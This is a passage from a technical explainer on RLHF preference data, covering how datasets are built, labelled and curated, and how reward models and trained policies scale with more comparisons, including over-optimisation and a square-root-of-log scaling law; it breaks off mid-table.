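| AI model | Constitutional AI, harmlessness (2022) | 182,831 |
| AI model (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback (2023) | about 300,000 |
| Mostly AI models, with some human checks | SynPref-40M (2025) | 40 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some pairs twice. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled SynPref-40M from more than 40 public collections and kept 26 million of its pairs for training. People guided the labelling of only about 1 million pairs, and AI models labelled many of those too.

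Even the size of one dataset can be unclear. For OpenAI's early collection of judgements on summaries, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives 64,000 pairs, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives 92,000 and *Llama 2* gives 176,625. The counts may cover different portions of the dataset.

Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much preference data their current models use. Shen and colleagues note that reports on these models stress the quality of this data but give few or no details. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

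### Five megabytes of judgement

The 40 million labels in SynPref-40M contain at most 1 bit each, or 5 megabytes in total, about the size of one compressed song. If the 80 million answers are as long as those in Meta's data, which average 234 tokens, they contain about 19 billion tokens, or roughly 75 gigabytes of text. That is less than a thousandth of the 33 trillion tokens used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

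Counting pairs can also exaggerate how much human judgment the data contains. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but they aren't independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half as much as 36 independent choices. By this measure, all of InstructGPT's training rankings contain less than 80 kilobytes of information. The overlap also made the reward model overfit after a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt at once.

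### What makes the data good?

Developers first check how often raters agree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

Filtering can make agreement between raters look much higher. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to rate each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

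| Labels included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| The three closest ratings per pair, without pairs on which even these differed widely | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

HelpSteer3-Preference reports agreement of 0.89 between annotators after similar filtering. This figure measures agreement only among the labels that were kept, not how often people agree when they first see two answers. Filtering removes careless mistakes, but it also removes questions on which thoughtful people differ, so a reward model trained on the remaining data can't learn about those disagreements.

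Some label noise does little harm. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets, and the reward models they trained kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages look high partly because random guessing, which is right half the time, would keep 71% of a best accuracy of 70%.

Raters also need to know the subject. Anthropic didn't expect its crowdworkers to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for software questions and fluency for questions in other languages. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the web but not use language models.

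Varied prompts matter because a reward model may not score responses accurately on topics missing from its training data. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. HelpSteer3-Preference covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages other than English, and its prompts come from real conversations.

Finally, the answers should come from the model the developer is training or a closely related one, which researchers call on-policy data. As the model improves, it writes answers unlike those in the old pairs, and the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly. Meta therefore collected new comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest version of Llama 2. Anthropic updated its models about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 more comparisons of their answers.

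Preference pairs lose some of their value as models change, unlike the web pages used in pre-training, which are as useful for the next model as for the last one. Older pairs still have some value, and Meta saw no harm from keeping older public datasets in its mixture.

### What does it cost?

Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as small. The supplier delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The $500,000 is about 9% of the estimated cost of training DeepSeek-V3, and the data may improve only one generation of a model. Lambert thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

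He gives no price per label, but reading time indicates how much labour is involved. The two answers in a pair from Meta's data average about 350 words in total. One person reading 240 words a minute would need about 35,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work, just to read the answers in Meta's 1.42 million pairs. Reading 40 million pairs of the same length would take nearly 500 years. Having several people judge each pair multiplies the work, which is why most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater.

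Judging answers is easier than writing them. Meta stopped collecting written demonstrations after 27,540 because its model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, and it moved more of the effort to comparisons.

### Labels from AI models

Datasets can reach millions of pairs because using an AI judge removes most of the human labour. SynPref-40M was built in two stages. In the first, people labelled some pairs, and language models labelled similar ones using the human decisions as examples. In the second, a reward model trained on these labels helped filter the remaining pairs without further human work.

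AI judges have biases of their own. GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. The order of the answers also affects AI judges more than it affects people. In HelpSteer2-Preference, human raters chose the second answer 5 percentage points more often than the first, while the paper cites position biases of 25–75% for GPT-4 and Claude. Liu and colleagues randomised the order to limit this effect.

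People also have biases that a model can learn from their labels. Lambert lists a liking for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. Random mistakes partly cancel out as a dataset grows, but a bias shared by all the labels does not. If an AI judge prefers longer condolence letters, a reward model trained on a million more of its labels will only learn that preference more precisely.

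## Do reward models improve with more preference data?

More preference pairs make a reward model better at rejecting wrong or flawed answers, provided the model is large enough or the pairs are clean. The evidence that they help with matters of taste is weaker. Most of the evidence comes from two 2025 studies that scaled up very different kinds of data, one by Alibaba's Qwen team and one by the Chinese company Skywork AI.

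### Fifteen million pairs from a forum

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, ran a scaling study much like those for pre-training. They took preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and scored each reply by its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted it. This gave them about 15 million pairs, or 30 billion tokens.

The source of the preference data mattered a great deal. In a preliminary test with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on StackExchange chose correctly 84% of the time on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The same model scored 77% when trained on Reddit instead, and 69% when trained on Quora. The vote margin made little difference overall. The topic also made little difference, as training on pairs from the mathematics site alone gave 83%.

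The team then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once. As training went on, they measured the loss on twelve tests from other sources:

| Type of test | What the model has to do | Effect of more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers (3 tests) | Reject a fluent answer with a planted error, or one that is off topic or incomplete | Loss fell as a power law at all three sizes |
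| Known answers (6 tests) | Prefer the correct answer in mathematics, code, science or precise instructions | 1.5B: no improvement on any test. 7B: slight improvement on two, but worse on others. 72B: steady improvement on all |
| Subjective (3 tests) | Predict the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained raters or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose at all three sizes |

Whether loss falls predictably with more preference data therefore depends on the kind of judgement. Wang and colleagues call the pattern on judgements with known answers emergent, because only the largest model improved throughout. But the study tested only three model sizes, and the largest was ten times the size of the next, so it can't show whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually.

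In the 72-billion-parameter run, the training loss also dropped abruptly after about 12.6 million pairs, just as the gradient (which determines how training adjusts the parameters) briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. Each pair was new to the model, so it can't simply have memorised repeated examples. But a sudden drop in one run is weak evidence that the model's representation of preferences changed. A second run with the pairs in a different order would help show whether the drop came from the model or from that stretch of data.

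### Why did the subjective tests stay flat?

Wang and colleagues blame style, especially length. On StackExchange the longer reply usually wins, so a model can lower its loss quickly by favouring long answers. Early in training, their model picked the preferred reply in 82% of pairs where people chose the longer one, but in only 57% where they chose the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose, so the model relied less on length as it saw more data. That would hurt its score on any test whose labels favour long, heavily formatted answers.

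To check this, the paper added length and formatting to the prediction as separate factors, so that a model was no longer penalized for ignoring them. The 72-billion-parameter model then predicted the visitors' and trained raters' choices better than the 7-billion one, though it remained slightly worse at predicting GPT-4's. More preference pairs still didn't help, and the paper leaves that as an open question.

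Length and formatting can't be the whole reason the loss didn't fall. It also didn't fall on the trained raters' labels, where correcting for style hardly changed the results.

Disagreement between raters might also flatten the curve. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. If raters choose independently, even a perfect model could predict a single rater's choice at most 84% of the time. At the 63% agreement that Anthropic measured, the limit would be about 75%. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the best version of WorldPM reached 68% accuracy and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model later reached 77%, so WorldPM's curve had evidently levelled off before it reached any such limit.

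The choice of judge also affects the result. In another experiment, a language model wrote 256 answers to each question, WorldPM picked the best, and an AI judge compared the picks with another model's answers. On Arena Hard, whose judge has instructions to value concise answers, the results kept improving until WorldPM had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instructions, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM did best after 600,000. The two tests also use different questions, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

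### Forum votes as a head start

A developer can also train on forum votes first and then on purpose-made preference data. Wang and colleagues tried this with three datasets, which they describe as containing about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human preferences. However, GPT-4 rather than people labelled the middle dataset, UltraFeedback, and the name of the largest one in the paper's link includes "80K" rather than "800K".

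The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model without and with the forum stage, averaged here from the paper's separate scores.

| Tests | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers (8) | 69.7 → 74.9 | 72.2 → 75.5 | 78.1 → 79.0 |
| Flawed answers (3) | 83.0 → 86.4 | 84.0 → 83.5 | 85.9 → 85.5 |
| Subjective (3) | 80.2 → 81.4 | 80.9 → 81.7 | 82.0 → 82.6 |
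| Safety (4) | 89.2 → 90.0 | 90.0 → 89.6 | 87.0 → 86.6 |

On tests with known answers, training on forum votes first added 5.2 points with the smallest dataset and 0.8 with the largest. Forum votes seem to work mainly as a substitute for labels that the developer doesn't have. They are an imperfect substitute, because the largest dataset alone did better on these tests than forum votes plus the smallest dataset, although the datasets also differ in quality and subject.

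Wang and colleagues concede in their discussion that developers can now check most answers in mathematics and code with rules, so they need reward models chiefly for subjective work, such as judging a condolence letter. For that work, they recommend better ways of collecting and modelling preferences rather than more pre-training on votes. The gains from scale are therefore largest in mathematics and code, where rules can most easily replace reward models.

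### Twelve million pairs that did not help

Liu and colleagues at Skywork started with much messier data. In SynPref-40M, their collection of public datasets, over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models. In an experiment on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data did not improve their reward model. They also trained a model on all the popular open datasets combined. It averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the model trained on the best single dataset.

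Their remedy was to curate the pairs in two stages. The first stage had eight rounds, each with these steps:

1. Train a reward model on pairs that AI judges have labelled, and test it on pairs that people have checked.
2. For each pair that the model gets wrong, find up to eight similar ones in the unchecked pool. If the model is right, find fewer, down to a single pair when it is 90% confident.
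3. Have several AI judges label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their verdicts.
4. Have people check more pairs. They must use a search engine to verify facts and may have a language model run code, but the final decision is theirs.

For the second, automatic stage, Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They kept a pair from the remaining pool if its label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

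The reward model kept improving as curated preference pairs were added, with the largest gain in the second stage, which added the most data. Adding the pairs rejected during curation, with their labels reversed, improved it further. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 1.8% of the 16 million pairs, about 290,000, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### Does curation need people?

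Liu and colleagues compared several ways of curating the same pool to find out which part of the process mattered. Curation by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI judges without them.

It would be easy to conclude that human judgement is the missing ingredient, but a second experiment suggests otherwise:

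| What the human annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No human curation (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions but labelled a different subset of the data each time. Reward models trained on those subsets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided human choice is within the noise. Most of the improvement came from telling annotators what to look for and giving them the means to check it. Both experiments cover only the first of the eight rounds, because the full process was too slow to repeat.

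Fewer than 20 human annotators produced about 100,000 labels over roughly nine months, at a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a week and an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each. These labels amount to well under 1% of the 26 million pairs used for the final models.

### Quantity or quality?

Skywork's rising curve doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity. Each round added pairs and also improved the reward model that helped choose them, so later pairs may have been better.

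A single training run on curated data gives a cleaner comparison. The previous open record was about 73 on the six benchmarks that Skywork used at the time, and the early model passed it after training on 290,000 pairs. The finished model, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 86 on the same benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the finished model used a later version of the dataset, but it suggests that most of the benefit came after the first 290,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues also report diminishing returns. They did not fit a scaling law, so we can't use their results to forecast the effect of 260 million pairs.

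The starting model matters too. With the same preference data, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across the seven benchmarks when built on Llama 3.1, but 79.3 when built on Qwen3. That is a difference of 6.5 points, compared with the 8.4 points gained by making the Qwen3 version 13 times bigger (from 70.9 to 79.3). Part of a reward model's apparent skill at judging comes from the pre-training and other training its base model had already received.

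Curation also changes what the reward model learns. Skywork's annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial questions and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. About three-quarters of the pairs in the first stage were objective. A model trained on such data may get better at recognising correct answers without learning much about how people's tastes differ.

Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to filtering with a reward model. They trained a new model only on forum pairs whose votes contradicted an existing reward model's scores. The new model chose correctly on just 16–20% of RewardBench pairs, far worse than guessing. The rejected votes therefore reflected a consistent preference opposite to the benchmark's, rather than random noise. Wang and colleagues regard these votes as genuine preferences and warn that filtering them out merely trains the new model to reproduce the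 old one's judgments.

Skywork's reversed labels may correct mistakes, or they may fit the data to the kinds of answers the benchmarks reward. Either could raise benchmark scores, so a higher score doesn't show which explanation is right. People who judged a sample agreed with 92% of the reversals, which supports the first explanation, but they may have judged answers by the same standards as the filter.

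How much filtering helps depends on the source of the data. In WorldPM's experiments, removing the pairs that a reward model disagreed with raised the RewardBench score from 69% to 85% for Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for StackExchange, where the moderators are stricter. Quantity still matters, but adding more pairs helps only if they are good enough. This is consistent with the scaling hypothesis in something like Amodei's wide sense, which already includes data quality, but it doesn't support the simpler belief that collecting more pairs of any kind improves a reward model.

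### Reward models without human preferences

Another way around the shortage of labels is to train the reward model on a task that needs no human labels. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called POLAR, in which the reward model learns to tell whether two answers came from the same language model. For each prompt, one language model writes two answers and another writes a third. The reward model sees the first answer as a reference and learns to score the second higher than the third. The label is always correct, and producing it requires only generating the text.

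On this task, the loss followed power laws. With five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 54 billion tokens, Dou and colleagues found

loss = 0.9 × *N*^(−0.0425) and loss = 2.4 × *C*^(−0.0342)

where *N* is the number of parameters and *C* is the training compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 8%. The fits are close, but they say nothing about how performance changes with the number of human judgements.

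Recognising a common author is also a different skill from recognising a good answer, because a reward model could identify an author by turns of phrase. POLAR therefore has a second stage, in which people rank three answers to the same prompt. The model takes the best answer as the reference and learns to score the second-best above the worst. It still needs a good reference whenever a developer uses it. For example, to score a new condolence letter, it needs a good one to compare it with.

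The method does seem to help in practice. Dou and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to train InternLM3-8B, a small open language model, and measured its average over 20 benchmarks:

| Reward model used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 56.5 |
| Conventional, trained on the same human rankings | 59.7 |
| Same, with a reference answer | 60.8 |
| Same, with a reference answer and POLAR pre-training | 63.2 |

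The pre-training accounts for 2.4 points of the 6.7-point gain. The same paper also includes an independent test of WorldPM. A version of WorldPM produced better results than four other conventional reward models for each of the four language models in the study, but it was also much larger, with 72 billion parameters compared with at most 27 billion for the others.

*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, a pilot study presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, makes preference data from the beginnings and continuations of ordinary web pages. Training on just 11 million tokens of mathematical text raised accuracy on RewardBench v2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by up to 7.7 points on average and by up to 16.1 on mathematics. Scores for safety and general questions also rose. The resulting reward models matched or outperformed similar-sized ones trained on labelled data,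 both in choosing between answers and in training language models on mathematics.

Such a large gain from so little text suggests that the training mostly draws out knowledge the base model already has. Both methods support the idea that reward models can scale, but they are not evidence that human preference data scales, because they use an objective that is closer to pre-training and whose labels don't require human annotation.

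### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

All these results depend on benchmarks, and a reward model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for sequences as short as five words, in the answers as well as the prompts, and found no further real copies. This is a careful check for copied text, but it could miss a reworded question. Wang and colleagues report no such check. Some of their test questions come from well-known public collections, and StackExchange users may have discussed the same problems.

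Training data can also resemble a test without copying it. Skywork trained a set of reward models, each on a single public dataset. The one trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena was the best at predicting other Arena votes, at 69.4%, but it averaged only 61.7 over the seven benchmarks, well below most of the others. A high score on one benchmark may therefore mean only that the training data came from a similar source.

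Reward models can do well on some tests by relying on superficial features such as length. In one set of programming questions, Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku's correct answers tended to be its shorter ones, with a correlation of −0.62 between length and correctness. A reward model could have scored well on this set by favoring short answers, without understanding any code, so they removed Haiku's answers to these questions from their tests.

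An even more important question is whether a higher-scoring reward model is more useful for training. Liu and colleagues used four of Skywork's reward models to train two small language models, then tested them on open-ended questions. The scores below are averages over four such tests.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B after training | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
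|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The older 8-billion-parameter model and the new 4-billion-parameter one scored almost the same on RewardBench, but the older model made Llama worse and the new one improved it by 5 points. The average score across seven benchmarks correctly ranked all four reward models by their effect on both language models. This is encouraging, although four models from one company are a small sample.

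POLAR is a counterexample. Its versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters were about equally accurate at predicting preferences, but Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.7 after training with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger. Without POLAR's pre-training, the reward models still predicted preferences competitively but were clearly worse for training. One likely reason is that accuracy measures only whether the better of two existing answers gets the higher score, not how large the difference is. It also can't cover the new answers that a language model will write as it learns to earn higher scores.

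## Does more preference data make the trained model better?

More preference data improves a model's answers, but the gain seems to grow very slowly. In the most detailed study so far, the gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That study used an AI model in place of human raters and selected answers instead of training a policy, so the result still needs testing under realistic conditions. The gain also depends on how strongly the developer optimizes the policy for high scores.

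### Best-of-N and distance from the starting model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*N* selection, which doesn't change the language model's parameters. The language model writes *N* answers to a prompt, such as 16 condolence letters, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Researchers measure how far such a method moves the answers from those of the starting model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's answers, the same quantity that RLHF penalises. It is zero if both policies give every answer the same probability. If a model used to write formal letters half the time and now always does, with no other change, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. For best-of-N there is an exact formula:

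KL = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The divergence in best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so raising it from 5.9 to 10 nats takes 60 times as many answers.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model copies human judgement imperfectly, so an answer can earn a high score without being good. To measure this directly, people would have to judge new answers at every stage of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model stand in for people:

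1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which they kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They called these proxies.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

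As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

| Method | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | *d*(α − β*d*) |
| Reinforcement learning | *d*(α − β log *d*) |

α and β are fitted constants. A larger α makes the gain rise faster at first, and a larger β makes over-optimisation begin sooner. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At 16 nats, the gain falls to 0.8.

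Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so a developer could optimize against them further before the gold score fell. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning are hard to compare at equal divergence, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence to reach the same score.

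Random error explains only part of the gap between the two scores. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus noise, some answers score highly by luck. When quality and noise vary equally and both follow bell curves, half of any rise in the proxy's score is a real improvement in quality, so this kind of noise can slow the gain but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training pairs. For example, if the longer answer was always the better one in those pairs, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long.

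Lambert describes the same pattern in ordinary RLHF runs, where the training reward keeps rising while scores on other tests peak and then decline. DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

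Gao's team also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Training on the same data four times was no better than training on it once, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could not say how much another 10,000 labels would help.

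They did calculate the value of collecting labels in stages. If a developer covers the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gain under reinforcement learning increases by β*d* log *k*. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round, but didn't test this. Still, the result supports Meta's and Anthropic's practice of collecting comparisons in weekly batches.

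### The square-root-logarithm law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing equation for data. They find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With few comparisons, pushing the policy harder doesn't help, and if the policy has to stay close to its starting point, more comparisons don't help either.

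The proof uses a simplified world in which the quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction *p* of the answers relevant. A policy that knows nothing about quality gets an average answer. The proof then limits the possible improvement in two ways:

- **Divergence.** Very good answers are rare, so a policy has to move a long way from its starting point to produce them reliably. Moving it by *K* nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2*K*).
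- **Data.** *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about any other answer, so it can't do better than pick the best of these.

The logarithm comes from the second limit, because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows:

| Number of draws | Expected best, in standard deviations above average |
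|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Together the two limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this bound. The developer picks about √(2*M*) answers and compares every pair to rank them completely, so 300,000 comparisons would rank 774 answers. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked answer from a random group of relevant ones, which is kept small enough to stay within the limit on divergence. Since log √*M* is half of log *M*, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound when *M* and *K* are large. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, because the developer can rank answers by their share of wins, and the errors average out.

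The law also suggests that *K*, the distance to push a policy, should grow with log *M*. In best-of-N, divergence grows with log *N*, so a hundred times more comparisons would justify choosing from about a hundred times more answers.

### How well does the law fit?

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, had a small language model write 600 answers to each, and split the answers into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each could achieve on 128 new prompts, choosing from up to 8,192 answers.

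Besides best-of-N, they tried tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its proxy score. Tilting imitates ideal reinforcement learning without any training. For each set-up, they fitted a curve of the form *a* + *b* × *f*(*M*) to ten proxies and compared four choices of *f*. The table shows the share of the variation that each curve explains in four of the ten set-ups.

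| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log *M* | log *M* | √*M* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but it distinguishes √log *M* from log *M* much less decisively. For the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well in every set-up, with log *M* slightly ahead when labels were noisy. With exact labels and larger proxies, √log *M* fit better by a margin unlikely to be chance. The abstract's claim that the law explains 97–99% of the variation holds only for exact labels. With noisy labels, which are closer to what people produce, the figure was about 95–96%.

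Suppose a developer increases its comparisons from 300,000 to 30 million. The square root of ln *M* rises from 3.55 to 4.15, so a gain proportional to it would grow by 17%. Doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to 1 trillion.

The fitted curves also include the constant *a*, which would change the 17% but doesn't affect the ratio of one improvement to another. The next hundredfold increase in data would add 59% of the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons under √log *M*, and 74% under log *M*. The choice of curve therefore matters for a long-range forecast, but returns diminish steeply under both.

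By the published Chinchilla constants, a hundred times more pre-training text reduces the part of the loss caused by limited data to about 28% of its earlier size. That looks like a far larger improvement than the reward gain from more preference data, but the two are measured on different scales. Loss is in nats, while the reward gain is in standard deviations of a gold model's score, and nobody has shown how much either matters to users. A 17% higher reward might be barely noticeable, or it might remove a fault that annoys everyone.

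### What the law leaves out

The assumption that answers vary independently is the least realistic part of the theory. If they did, comparing two condolence letters would reveal nothing about a third, whereas a real reward model can learn that letters mentioning the dead person by name tend to be better. Taken literally, the proof would imply no gain on the 128 test prompts, because none of their answers had been in a comparison. Aouad and colleagues use *p* as a rough measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts, but they don't derive it from the behaviour of a reward model. The close fit is therefore good evidence that growth is slow, but weaker evidence that the proof correctly explains why.

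The bell curve is less of a worry. Gold scores for four sample prompts were visibly lopsided, and the law fitted the experiment anyway.

All the labels came from an AI model, which applies one consistent standard even when the researchers add random noise. People disagree with one another and with themselves, and may care about qualities that the gold model doesn't measure. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged the dataset by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so their curve can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They only selected or reweighted answers and did not train a policy.

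### What happens when developers train a policy?

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies and reward models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. In one experiment they trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose steadily, but scores on tests of skills such as mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

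They also varied the size of the reward model and the number of answers the policy wrote to each prompt during training. The policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before this training, and the following afterwards:

| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Moving to the larger reward model with four answers per prompt added 1.2 points, but then going from four answers to 16 added only 0.1. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, the smaller reward model gave better results, and using 16 answers per prompt made the policy worse. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model had overfitted to noise in the human preferences.

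Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had seen the same tendency in smaller models. One plausible reason is that a stronger policy already avoids most of the mistakes that a fixed reward model can detect.

The 200,000 prompts at which the gains plateaued had no human labels, so the plateau isn't evidence that more preference pairs don't help. The prompts gave the policy more practice against a reward model whose training data stayed the same. By the square-root-logarithm law, this raises *K* while *M* is fixed, so the gain should stop growing. The training method may also have contributed to the plateau, since using the same reward model to pick the best answer improved results considerably more than training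 the policy did.

More data for the reward model did help. Hou and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. They found that, for the same number of training examples, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. Performance rose almost linearly as they added questions. The labels marked whether solutions were correct, so the result may not apply to matters of taste.

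The Allen Institute for AI reported a similar pattern for DPO when it developed Tulu 3, an open model released in 2024. Performance improved with the number of distinct prompts, while adding more answer pairs for the same prompts helped less. If prompt variety matters this much, the curve Aouad and colleagues found may already reflect the better way to enlarge a dataset.

ByteDance's study *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes poor returns from additional data to policies learning to exploit the reward model and their answers becoming too alike. It proposes selecting prompts more carefully and using rewards that are harder to exploit. Like Skywork's curation of preference pairs, these methods make better use of data instead of adding more.

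### What comparisons cannot convey

A comparison shows which answer is better, but not by how much. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue that this missing information can leave a model far from its best performance, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of its own latest answers.

They treat a pre-trained model as a collection of strategies for answering questions. Post-training teaches the model when to use each strategy, but the model can't always identify the one that suits a particular question. In the example below, a case from the paper with numbers added, a model has to use one strategy for all three questions.

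| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on question 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Quality on question 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
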